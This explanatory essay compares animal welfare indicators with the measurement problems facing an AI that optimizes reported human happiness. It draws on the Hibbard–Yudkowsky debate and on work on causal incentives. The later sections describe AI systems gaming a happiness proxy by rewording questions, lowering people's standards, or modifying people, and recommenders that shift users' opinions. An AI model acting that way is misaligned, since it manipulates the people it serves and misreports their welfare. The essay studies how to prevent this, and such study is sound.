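# Where animal welfare assessment stops being a guide for AI that optimizes measured human happiness

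## Why compare animal welfare assessment with an AI that maximizes measured happiness?

Animal welfare assessment means judging how well an animal's life is going from things an observer can record, such as its hormones, behaviour, choices and living conditions. Farm inspectors, zoos, charities and governments use the results to compare ways of keeping animals and decide what to change. Researchers disagree about what welfare is. A common view, and the relevant one for a comparison with human happiness, is that it consists of how the animal feels, good and bad, over time.

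An animal's feelings are a *hidden target*, a quantity that an outsider cannot measure directly, so a welfare inspector relies on *indicators*, observable things that give some evidence about the target. Human happiness is hidden in the same sense. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) points out that nobody has scientific certainty about the feelings of any adult other than themselves. People credit one another with feelings by a convenient agreement based on empathy.

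An AI system built to make people happier would therefore start, like the inspector, with imperfect signs of how its subjects feel. Welfare scientists have long worked with such signs in animals, which cannot tell them when a reading is wrong, and have often responded by combining many indicators and trusting none completely. This experience makes the field an appealing model for such an AI, though whether it is a good one depends on what happens when the system also tries to raise the signs it reads.

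### The indicators

Indicators of animal welfare fall into four main families. Physiological indicators measure the body, for instance the level of the stress hormone cortisol in the blood. Behavioural indicators include cries, postures and responses in the judgement bias test. In this test, a researcher teaches an animal that one signal means a treat and another means something worse, then presents a signal halfway between the two. An animal in a good mood is more likely to respond as if the treat were coming. Researchers have run versions of this test on mammals, birds, fish and honeybees. Choice-based indicators record what an animal chooses and how hard it will work to get it, such as how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest box. The fourth family covers housing and care, including clean water, room to lie down and company, which an assessor can score without looking at the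 animal.

Water and companionship are *causal indicators* of welfare because they help bring about a good state. Cries and hormone levels result from the animal's state, so they are *effect indicators*. An assessor who finds a full trough knows that one cause of misery is absent, but not how any particular cow feels. A cow's posture is evidence of how that cow feels, but it gives little clue about what to fix.

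Most of this has a human counterpart. A camera can detect a smile, and a wristband can detect a racing heart. A company can count the hours a customer spends in an app, which is a choice-based indicator. Unlike hens, people can also give *self-reports*, statements of how they feel or how their lives are going. The two main kinds are life-satisfaction surveys, in which people rate their lives as a whole, often from 0 to 10, and momentary mood reports, in which they say how they feel right now, typically when prompted by a phone at odd times of day.

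### Wanting and liking

A strong reason not to rely on a single indicator of welfare comes from laboratory work on reward, where *wanting* (the motivation to get something) and *liking* (the pleasure of having it) appear to depend on partly separate brain systems. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that led them to this view. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so a researcher can infuse a solution into a rat's mouth and score its facial reaction. The experimenters used a neurotoxin to destroy nearly all of the rats' dopamine, a chemical messenger that most researchers then took to be the source of pleasure. Rats that had lost 98–99% of it in the brain's main reward regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but their faces still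 showed normal liking when a sweet solution reached their tongues. This reaction was not a fixed reflex, because after aversion training the same rats gaped at the taste they had formerly liked. Stimulating dopamine made rats pursue food harder without making them like it more.

An assessor who used only a choice test would have concluded that sugar gave the depleted rats no pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a review of the brain's feeding circuits, describes this as a general problem with tests of intake and choice. These tests require the animal to approach the food, so they measure motivation as well as pleasure, and the two can change independently.

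People show the same split. Robinson and Berridge cite Parkinson's patients who were short of dopamine and apathetic about rewards but still gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. They also cite cocaine users who could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users told the researchers that both buttons were worthless, but still pressed the cocaine button more often. A system that inferred happiness from choices would rank the cocaine button higher, while one that relied on ratings would rank the two equally. Only the disagreement between the two measures gives any sign of a problem, which is much of the reason to combine measures, as schemes such as the Welfare Quality protocol for farms routinely do.

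Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, disputes the theory behind this. He calls the dissociation "apparent" and argues that the same specification of a reward accounts both for working to get it and for the emotion on receiving it. The dispute may not matter much for measurement, because if a brain lesion can stop a rat from pursuing sugar without changing its facial reactions to the taste, then pursuit is a poor stand-in for pleasure.

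### From reading a measure to raising it

An inspector records a score and someone else decides what to do about it, whereas an AI system can act on the score directly. A *proxy* is an indicator that stands in for the goal when a system selects its actions or when its trainers reward it. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the system or its training searches for, or selects, whatever raises the proxy.

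Suppose a program picks a family's film for the evening and is scored on how many smiles a living-room camera detects. With ten films to choose from, the highest-scoring one is probably one the family enjoyed. If the program can instead search a million options, including laughing gas and a poster of grinning faces hung opposite the camera, the highest score will probably come from something nobody intended, even though the camera and the scoring rule are the same.

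In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) seriously proposed something close to this. He distrusted governing intelligent machines by rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to build in a motive. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into far more capable machines as the source of their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The capable machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and their predictions would count as reward too.

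Hibbard saw part of the danger himself. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average. He also suggested adding predicted quality-of-life measures like health and wealth, much as animal welfare scientists combine several measures.

### The argument over smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the design would be fatal. In a mailing-list argument in 2003, he said that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy the recognizer without improving anyone's life. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this described a reflex, and that intelligence means having a model of the world. He argued that an intelligent machine's model would associate happiness with family, food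 and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. As an example, he wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice is one of his own basic rewards, but it has never tempted him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard's list closely resembles a set of causal indicators. He thought a machine would come to value them much as babies, who at first respond to milk and warmth, develop a rich attachment to their mothers. The analogy is suggestive, but it is based on only one kind of mind.

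By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smileys. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI with Hibbard's recognizer would end up filling the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which tiny smileys would certainly not fool. Later that year, in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

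Yudkowsky (2006) replied to Hibbard that people call a system stupid when it misses what they were aiming at. The machine lacks that standard unless someone builds it in. It isn't given its code to review and reject if the goal is wrong, because it is that code. Yudkowsky soon granted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but he worried about which of them it would count as a smile.

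Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* quantifies the gap. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A rule that sorts all of them into "smile" and "not a smile" makes one yes-or-no decision per image, so there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible rules. Each labelled example settles the decision for only one image, so a million different examples still leave $2^{2^{65536}-1000000}$ rules that fit them. Only some of these classify the molecular smiley as a "smile". The learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalize one way and not another, selects among them, and the examples don't guarantee that this tendency matches what the trainers had in mind.

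Hibbard (2006) replied on June 15 that people agree about what counts as a human being well enough to know what they mean by it. A sufficiently intelligent machine that is rewarded for classifying things as people do will therefore learn to agree with them. He had already given up the hard-wired recognizer. In a design from 2004, one set of learning processes continually relearns what humans and their happiness look like, and is rewarded when people agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and its reward is the happiness that the first set recognizes. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem up a level, because the easiest thing to manufacture would now be a tiny speaker that chirps approval.

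Later evidence supports Hibbard on the narrow question of recognition. Current vision models can tell a cartoon smiley from a photographed face, and they sort ordinary pictures roughly as people do despite the astronomical number of possible rules. But Yudkowsky had another argument, which applies even if the recognizer is perfect. While a machine with exactly the human concept of a smile is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it can wire human faces into a permanent smile, and the recognizer would be correct to count them as smiling human faces.

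A correspondent on the list objected in June 2006 that pleasure posed much the same difficulty, since a machine could find the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard (2006) pointed to the distinction psychologists draw between hedonic happiness, which is pleasure, and eudaimonic happiness, which is closer to living well. Eudaimonic happiness is a better target, but the distinction does not provide an indicator for it.

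Neither man ran an experiment, and they were partly arguing about different questions. Hibbard wanted a demonstration that reinforcement learning itself must fail, while Yudkowsky wanted to see even one algorithm that avoided the problem. They left open whether a recognizer that matches people's judgments about everything people have seen so far will still match them in a world that the machine has rearranged. Hibbard claimed only that his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly AI, because he did not believe a proof was possible.

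Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different error. He wrote that the machine would maximize its reward by modifying people so that it could satisfy them more easily, and he declared the smiley-face argument moot. The new problem is harder in one respect, because the modified people would be actual people and their satisfaction might be sincere. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) responds by scoring each possible future by the values of people as they are now, so that the machine gains nothing by making them easier to please.

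### Three differences

An animal welfare inspector and Hibbard's machine rely on much the same kinds of signs. Their situations differ in three ways that affect how much the inspector's methods could help the machine's designers, and each difference may turn out to be one of kind or only of degree.

1. People can say how they feel. This ought to make a person's happiness easier to measure than a hen's, unless the words turn out to be one more indicator with faults of its own.
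2. An AI can act on the person it measures. An inspector scores a herd and drives away. A system in daily conversation with someone can change her circumstances, and it can also change her mood at the moment of asking, the answer she gives or the standard by which she judges her life.
3. Researchers validated animal indicators, by checking that they shift when treatment gets better or worse, while nothing was searching for ways to raise them. A posture that tracks comfort in ordinary barns may stop tracking it once a program has gone through thousands of barn designs looking for the one that produces the most of that posture.

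## How much does it help that people can say how they feel?

Suppose a program on a widower's phone asks him every evening how happy he is, from 0 to 10, and tonight he types 4. A farmer can learn something roughly comparable about a hen from her posture or how hard she will push a door. But the widower could also tell the program things no hen can convey. He might say that today was bad but his life as a whole has gone well, that his knee kept him awake, that he watched videos until two in the morning without enjoying them, or that he is still sad but less so than in the spring. He might also tell the program to stop asking, or object to the question because he is spending this year nursing his sister and isn't aiming for happiness.

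### What speech adds

A hunched posture and a complaint about a sore knee can both be effects of feeling bad, but the complaint also suggests a cause, so a listener has some idea what to fix. People are sometimes wrong about why they feel as they do, though. Someone who says they keep watching videos they don't enjoy has separated wanting from liking in one sentence. To separate the two in rats, researchers needed a neurotoxin and close study of the animals' faces. People can also compare how they feel now with how they felt in the spring, and no one else was with them for that whole time.

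People also draw on their values when they judge their lives as a whole. The psychology blog Replication Index argues that life-satisfaction judgements reflect people's own ideas of a good life, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as a mere proxy for pleasure. The widower may be satisfied with a year that contained very little pleasure. The OECD's current guidelines for national surveys, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), make a similar distinction. They divide the subject into life evaluation, affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things). They also advise surveyors to ask about good and bad feelings separately, because a person can have plenty of both in one day.

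The refusal and the objection are different because neither measures happiness. An animal can also refuse, by backing away from a trailer, but it can't tell its keeper that his goal is wrong. "Stop asking" is an instruction, and a program that recorded it as a missing value, or as a low mood to be lifted, would be treating it as data.

### Why an answer is still an effect indicator

Human feelings are hidden from observers, as animal feelings are, so the widower's 4 is a clue to how he feels, like the clues the farmer relies on. For this reason, the philosopher Heather Browning (2019) argues in *If I Could Talk to the Animals* that scientists shouldn't hold research on animal feelings to a higher standard than human psychology.

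An answer on a scale takes two steps, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out. A person first considers how he feels, then translates that feeling, which has no natural upper limit, into a number between fixed ends. If $s$ is the strength of the feeling and $r$ is the reported number, then

$$r = f(s),$$

where $f$ is the person's *reporting function*, his way of turning feelings into numbers. An outsider sees only $r$. When it rises from 4 to 6, the man may feel better, or he may feel the same and have a new idea of what a 6 is. A vet has the same trouble with cortisol, which rises with fear but also with exercise.

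*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) defines subjective well-being as a person's own evaluation of the quality of their life. If that evaluation is the target, a sincere answer comes very close to being the target itself, and it would be odd to tell a woman who judges her life a 7 that she is mistaken about her own judgement. But people may not have a judgement ready. One influential theory holds that they form one when asked, from whatever comes to mind. They may also not report it honestly. And if the aim is for people to feel good over time, which is the sense of welfare that humans and hens share, then a summary judgement is only evidence of whether they do.

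### The evidence that answers carry information

An indirect measure can still be a good one. A basic test is to ask the same people twice. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two answers was .59 for life satisfaction and .64 for net affect. Net affect is time spent in good feelings minus time spent in bad ones, taken from a diary of the day. Roughly three fifths of the differences between the women's life-satisfaction answers were stable, and the rest was noise or real change over the two weeks.

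Lucas reports a similar figure, .62, for people asked twice within an hour-long interview, when very little in their lives can have changed. Panel studies, which follow the same people for years, give somewhat higher estimates of about .67 to .75. Krueger and Schkade conclude that the measures are less reliable than those for education or income, but probably good enough for comparing group averages.

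Random error is much smaller in a group's average than in one person's answer. Suppose answers on a 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of .7. The random error in a single answer is then typically $2\sqrt{1-0.7}$, or about 1.1 points, so a rise from 4 to 5 in the widower's answer is very little evidence that he feels better. If 2,000 people answer, which is the smallest sample the OECD recommends, the random error in their average shrinks to about 0.02 points, provided their errors are independent.

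People could give the same wrong answer every time they are asked, so researchers also compare their answers with ratings from people who know them well. The two correlate at about .42, according to a meta-analysis that Lucas cites, which is well above chance but far from full agreement. When they differ, it's hard to say which is less accurate, since nobody has a true value to check either against.

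Later behaviour offers another check. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people for decades in Britain, Germany and Australia. The surveys recorded how satisfied people were with their housing, partner, job and health. Kaiser and Oswald looked at whether the same people had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital a year later, which they called "get-me-out-of-here" actions. In each country and domain, they compared a model containing the single satisfaction number with one containing a set of facts about the person, such as income, employment, education, marital status and region.

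The single satisfaction number predicted better than the facts in 9 of the 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. For German housing, the number accounted for 0.091 of the variation and the facts for 0.089. The number's largest advantage was for British jobs, at 0.044 against 0.020. The facts predicted better for Australian housing and for hospital visits in Britain and Australia. More strikingly, each step down the satisfaction scale went with a fairly similar rise in the chance of leaving, even when a person was compared only with themselves in other years. This would be surprising if people were picking numbers arbitrarily.

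The link between people's ratings and actions like quitting is good evidence that the ratings measure something real. It's weaker evidence that they measure how people feel, because quitting shows that a person wanted to leave. People can want something without liking it, as with the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless, so a rating could predict departures well by tracking motivation. For jobs and marriages, wanting and liking probably match most of the time. They are most likely to differ for products that people use compulsively, and an AI system might well be measuring happiness in those products.

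Self-report has also held up against a criticism that once looked very damaging, which was that people's ratings of their whole lives are worth little if pleasant weather can change them. In 1983 the psychologists Schwarz and Clore reported that people gave much higher ratings when they had been put in a good mood or were telephoned on a pleasant day. Five years later Schwarz and two other colleagues found that asking people about dating just before asking about their lives made the two answers agree much more closely.

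Lucas reviews larger replications of this work. The original mood studies averaged 11 participants per condition and typically found differences of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the procedures' effect on mood itself. Nine replications with five to ten times as many people found a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. A study of almost a million Americans found no systematic effect of the weather. The dating result also shrank when the study was repeated, perhaps because people think of their love lives without being reminded. One sizeable effect did hold up in a large sample. People gave lower ratings after answering questions about politics, but a single question that brought their attention back to their own lives removed the effect.

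Governments have largely accepted this evidence. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries measured life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys. The OECD (2025) says more than a decade of research has produced a consensus that such data are meaningful for outcomes that matter to policy.

### Unequal steps on the scale

The numbers on a happiness scale are in order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Suppose ten people in one town all answer 5, while in another town five people answer 2 and five answer 7. The second town's average is 4.5, so the first town looks happier. Now suppose going from 5 to 7 takes a much bigger improvement in feeling than going from 2 to 5, so that 2 and 5 keep their values but a 7 stands for a feeling of strength 12. The same answers then give the second town an average of 7, which makes it the happier one.

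The economists Bond and Lang (2019) showed how general this problem is in *The sad truth about happiness scales*. Ranking two groups by average happiness, without assuming anything about the spacing between points on the scale, requires conditions that they think real data are unlikely ever to meet. They reversed the standard result in each of nine prominent areas of happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible. Their working paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, lists the findings, which include the effects of marriage, children and disability and the dip in happiness in middle age.

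Critics replied that a reversal may be possible in principle but may require people to use the scale very strangely. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) examines when a reversal can happen. The ranking of the two towns can reverse because the second town has more people both above 6 and below 3. If one town had the larger share of people above every cut-off, the ranking would stay the same however the steps between answers were stretched. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, argues that the useful question is how close the steps are to equal.

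Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, whose latest version dates from June 2026, went and measured this. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The same people then arranged sliders along a line so that the gaps showed how far apart the numbers had felt. An 11-point scale has ten gaps, $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_{10}$, which together make up the whole line. The measure of unevenness is

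$$C = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta)}{\max \mathrm{SD}(\Delta)},$$

which is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the entire scale. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, and after corrections for careless answers, the average was 0.174.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly non-linear. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.3 of the line, so a score of 0.174 means the gaps typically differ from the average gap by about half its size. Sliders left at random positions would have scored about 0.3. The average person's steps are therefore much closer to equal than to the extreme case, but only around 40% closer to equal than random positions would be. But about 36% of people said they meant the steps to be equal, and other methods mostly gave lower scores. One method, which had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then give it in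 real units, produced a score of about 0.14.

Researchers re-ran the analyses in 73 published papers on well-being, covering more than 28,000 estimated effects. They found that plausible unevenness in how people use the response scale could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results. The share rose to about 60% if they allowed any scale that kept the answers in the same order. Results that were originally highly statistically significant nearly always stayed significant. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. Unemployment reliably lowers life satisfaction and income reliably raises it, but the amount of income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially across plausible ways of using the scale.

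An AI that tries to raise happiness would constantly need to know how much better one outcome is than another. Knowing that a raise and a shorter commute are both good for someone doesn't help much if the system can arrange only one. The comparison is even harder when the raise would go to one person and the shorter commute to another, because their scales may differ. Education and ethnicity explained a little of the variation in how people spaced their answers, and other characteristics explained almost none. Differences between people's scales may partly cancel out in a national average, but not in a decision about two people.

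### Shifting standards and poor memory

Even one person's scale may change over time. Suppose a woman rates her life at 8, loses the use of her legs and rates it 3, then rates it 7 two years later. She may have adapted, so that she feels nearly as good as before (in the equation, $s$ recovered). Or her standard may have moved, so that she now gives a 7 to a life she would once have called a 5 ($f$ changed). Her three ratings would be the same in either case.

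In an earlier draft of their paper, Bond and Lang (2016) tested disabled and non-disabled people together. They rejected the joint assumption that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that both groups turn feelings into numbers the same way. At least one of these assumptions is false, but the test doesn't show which, so it doesn't establish that disabled people use the scale differently. A researcher could ask the woman to rate her old life again by her present standards. If she now gives it a 9, her standard has probably shifted. But this relies on her memory of how she felt before the injury.

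Memory can also make reports of past feelings less reliable. Lucas describes a theory that people report a current feeling by looking inward and a recent one by recalling the episode, but fill in the distant past from general beliefs about how such situations feel. Someone asked how they felt on last year's holiday may therefore answer from a belief that holidays are pleasant. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found that colonoscopy patients' later ratings of the procedure reflected their pain at its worst moment and in its final minutes, and had little to do with how long it lasted.

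Asking people how they feel at the moment avoids most of this and is the obvious choice for an AI on a phone, but it isn't clearly better. In the studies Lucas reviews, people's ratings of their whole lives agreed with friends' reports and other criteria at least as well as their ratings of episodes from a recent day did. Repeating a question also seems to change how people interpret it. In personality experiments, people asked about several situations exaggerated the differences between the situations, apparently because they assumed the researcher wanted to hear about those differences. If an app questions someone five times a day, they may start to report ups and downs for the same reason.

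How people say they feel also depends on who is listening. According to the OECD, people report higher well-being over the telephone than face to face, and several studies find still lower answers on the web, although those differences may be small. The OECD also warns that people may be unwilling to discuss sensitive matters unless they are in private. Answering a question is partly a social act, and there is no reason to expect that to change when the listener is a machine.

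### Animals that answer and people who can't

Some animals can give something close to a report of how they feel if an experimenter gives them a way to do it, so speech makes people less different from hens than the discussion so far implies.

Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, taught birds to tell apart feeds of different colours, one of which contained a painkiller. Given a free choice, lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than birds that weren't lame, and the lamer the bird, the larger the share it ate. Their walking also improved with the dose. The bird's choice works rather like an answer to "does it hurt, and how much?", but an observer has to infer the pain from what the bird wants.

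Carey and Fry (1995), in *Evaluation of animal welfare by the self-expression of an anxiety state*, used a method that comes closer to asking an animal how it feels. They trained pigs to make one response for food after an injection of pentylenetetrazole, a drug that makes people intensely anxious, and a different response after a harmless injection. Only the pig's internal state distinguishes the two situations, so the pig has to use that state to get the food. The experimenter can then expose an undrugged pig to something stressful and see which response it makes. The drug response signals that the pig feels something like it did on the drug, though it may be recognizing a racing heart rather than a feeling of dread. The method also depends on human speech, because people had to tell researchers what the drug feels like.

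In *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, Mejdell and colleagues (2016) taught 23 horses to touch symbols on a board that meant "blanket on", "blanket off" and "no change". All 23 learned within 14 days, training for 10 to 15 minutes a day. They tended to ask for a blanket when it was cold, wet and windy and to go without one in good weather. A horse that touches "blanket on" gives the same kind of answer as the widower when he says what he would like. But it can't say anything its trainers left off the board, such as that the blanket itches.

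Like the hen, infants and many other people can't say how they feel. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to say whether she is in pain, and may have stopped being able to describe her week years earlier. The OECD's recommendations cover late adolescents and adults, and reject answers that one member of a household gives about another's well-being. This is sensible for a survey, but it leaves out anyone who can't answer for themselves.

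Clinicians can't leave these patients out, so nurses who look after people with advanced dementia often use a checklist called PAINAD. It scores breathing, moaning or crying, facial expression, body language and how easily someone can console the patient, each from 0 to 2. A similar checklist for young children, FLACC, covers the face, legs, activity, crying and consolability. An animal welfare inspector would recognize the kinds of signs on both lists. An AI assessing these people would have to combine several outward signs, much as the inspector does, and couldn't ask them whether it had read the signs correctly.

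### When the listener also talks

Mood and weather have weak effects on reported happiness, which is reassuring about ordinary surveys but less so about a system that talks to the same person every day. The experiments tested brief, fixed nudges on strangers, not an interviewer who knew the person well, tried many approaches and kept the ones that produced a higher number.

Survey designers try to limit the interviewer's influence. The OECD tells them to use the exact wording provided, to place well-being questions near the start, and never to put them straight after questions about income, politics or anything else likely to stir strong feelings. A conversational assistant breaks most of these rules in the course of being useful. It may have spent an hour on the widower's debts before it asks how he is, and it may word the question differently each time. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*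 (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that assistants are especially helpful because they can talk naturally and adapt to each user, but that these same features leave people vulnerable to inappropriate influence.

If the designers reward the system for raising measured happiness, it gains as much from changing $f$ as from changing $s$, and talking to people may well be an easier way to change $f$. A large sample wouldn't help either. Averaging reduces independent errors, but one assistant that speaks to millions of people can push all their answers in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce that shared error.

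Fuller answers are open to the same influence. Over a year of evenings with the widower, a system could change the reasons he gives, how he remembers the spring, and whether he still objects to the question.

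## What changes when the system that measures a person can also act on them?

Suppose a woman rates her day from 0 to 10 on her phone every evening. For months she has averaged 6, partly because a knocking boiler keeps her awake. The program that collects her ratings can also send emails for her, choose when to prompt her for a rating, and talk with her about her day. By spring she averages 8.

The program may have got her landlord to repair the boiler. It may have stopped asking "How was your day?" at eleven at night and started asking "What went well today, and how would you rate the day?" just after dinner. Or it may have told her each evening that most people her age sleep badly, until she stopped expecting a full night's sleep and rated her days higher.

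### Three routes to the same number

For an inspector who only watches, the important causal link is from the animal's feelings to the score. A system that can act on the person has several ways to reach the score:

- action → feelings → rating
- action → rating
- action → standards → rating

The boiler repair raises the rating by improving how the woman feels. The new question raises it directly. The talk about sleep lowers the standard she uses to judge a day.

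If the designers score the program only on her rating, an 8 counts the same however it came about. The repair then has no scoring advantage, and any penalty for effort, delay or the risk of failure puts it at a disadvantage. Landlords take weeks to answer and sometimes refuse, while a new question takes no time. Training has the same bias because it reinforces whatever raises the rating most reliably.

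Changing the woman's standards is harder to judge than rewording the question. If she expects less sleep, a bad night may bother her less. She would then actually feel better, and the diagram would need another arrow from standards to feelings. Therapists and good friends often help people this way. Whether it was kind here depends partly on whether the claim about sleep was true and whether she would have agreed to the approach, and the rating includes neither.

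### When an objective rewards changing someone

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise test for whether an objective rewards a system for changing something. They start with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with a node for the system's decision, nodes for the things it might affect, and a node for its utility, the number it maximizes. Arrows run from causes to effects. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

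$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U(X_d) \mid o\,].$$

The left-hand side is the utility the system expects from its best policy, given the information $o$ it has when it decides. The right-hand side is the utility the system would expect if $X$ took the value $X_d$ that some action $d$ would have given it and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose the program's single best policy is to lower the woman's expectations, and she then answers 8. If her standards were what they would have been had the program said nothing, and everything else stayed the same, she would answer 6. Because her answers differ, the program has a control incentive over her standards.

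Designers can tell from the diagram, without the numbers, whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the utility through $X$. The woman's feelings and her standards both lie on such chains, and so does the wording of the question if it has its own node. The designers wanted an incentive to control her feelings, but because they rewarded the rating, they also got incentives to control her standards and the wording.

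The same paper applies the test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. It might, for example, promote posts that stir strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, or whether a system will act on it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity. They also expect the incentive to depend on the system's power, since a program that can influence people easily has more to gain from trying. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a similar distinction between intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy,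 and a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from controlling the variable.

### Inspectors disturb animals too

Animal welfare assessors can also affect the animals they measure. An inspector who walks into a barn may frighten the hens she has come to score, and a vet's needle can raise the cortisol level the vet is trying to measure. One could therefore object that an AI that affects people while measuring them is only a worse case of an old problem.

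The important difference is why the disturbance happens. The inspector may make the hens look worse than they are, but she didn't choose her way of walking to produce a particular score. She disturbs every flock in roughly the same way, so she can wait for the birds to settle or compare farms visited under the same conditions. Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish incidental influence from influence that is part of a systematic pattern aimed at some outcome. The formal definition of a control incentive also excludes side effects, which are changes that don't affect the system's utility.

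Suppose there are 100 reasonable ways to word the evening question, and each shifts the average answer up or down by an amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. A surveyor who picks a wording because it is clear will typically be off by about half a point, in either direction. A program that tries all 100 and keeps the one with the highest answers will typically raise the average answer by about 1.25 points without making anyone feel better. If the designers notice this and subtract 1.25 points, the program can then look for the time of day that gets the highest answers.

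Animal welfare assessment, too, involves both people who only record a score and people who benefit from raising it. Inspectors assess the animals, but farmers and breeders act on them, and some farmers and breeders gain from a good result.

### Taking the unwanted routes out of the calculation

If the trouble is that the objective rewards every route to a high score, designers could try to reward only some of those routes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what a good outcome for it would be and deliberate action can easily do harm there. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, and the standards by which someone judges her life seem to qualify too.

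Their method computes the value of each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. In their notation the system maximizes

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a},$$

where $a$ is the action under consideration, $\pi$ is the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have been under the default action $\bar a$. Let the woman's standards be the delicate state and let the default be saying nothing about sleep. The calculation then gives the talk about sleep a 6, because it holds her standards where they would have been anyway. The boiler repair still gets an 8. The program now has a reason to write to the landlord.

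Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent computes its reward as though the person were still on the path, in which case the short way earns nothing, so it takes the long way and collects 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, but doesn't cause them in order to earn more reward.

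They also tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific recommenders changed users' preferences less than ordinary ones did and were about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the recommendations were random, so a system with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident.

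The method therefore also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which won't open if you fumble with it but opens easily when pressed in the right places. People's life-satisfaction ratings may be somewhat like this. They hold up well against the weather and passing moods, but that doesn't show they would hold up against deliberate manipulation.

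The method has other considerable drawbacks, and some are more serious when the target is happiness rather than clicks. Designers must draw a correct causal graph and choose a default for how the woman's standards develop. They could simulate how her standards would have developed under a policy they trust, adopt a rule for how standards usually change, or freeze her standards as they were at the start. When there is more than one step, experiments alone generally can't measure the effect along a chosen causal path, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions.

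They also need to observe the delicate state, at least in part. In the ice-cream example, anyone can see where the person is standing. But the woman's feelings and standards are both hidden, and the program learns about them mostly through an answer that mixes the two. Without another way to tell them apart, it can't reliably hold one fixed while counting improvements in the other.

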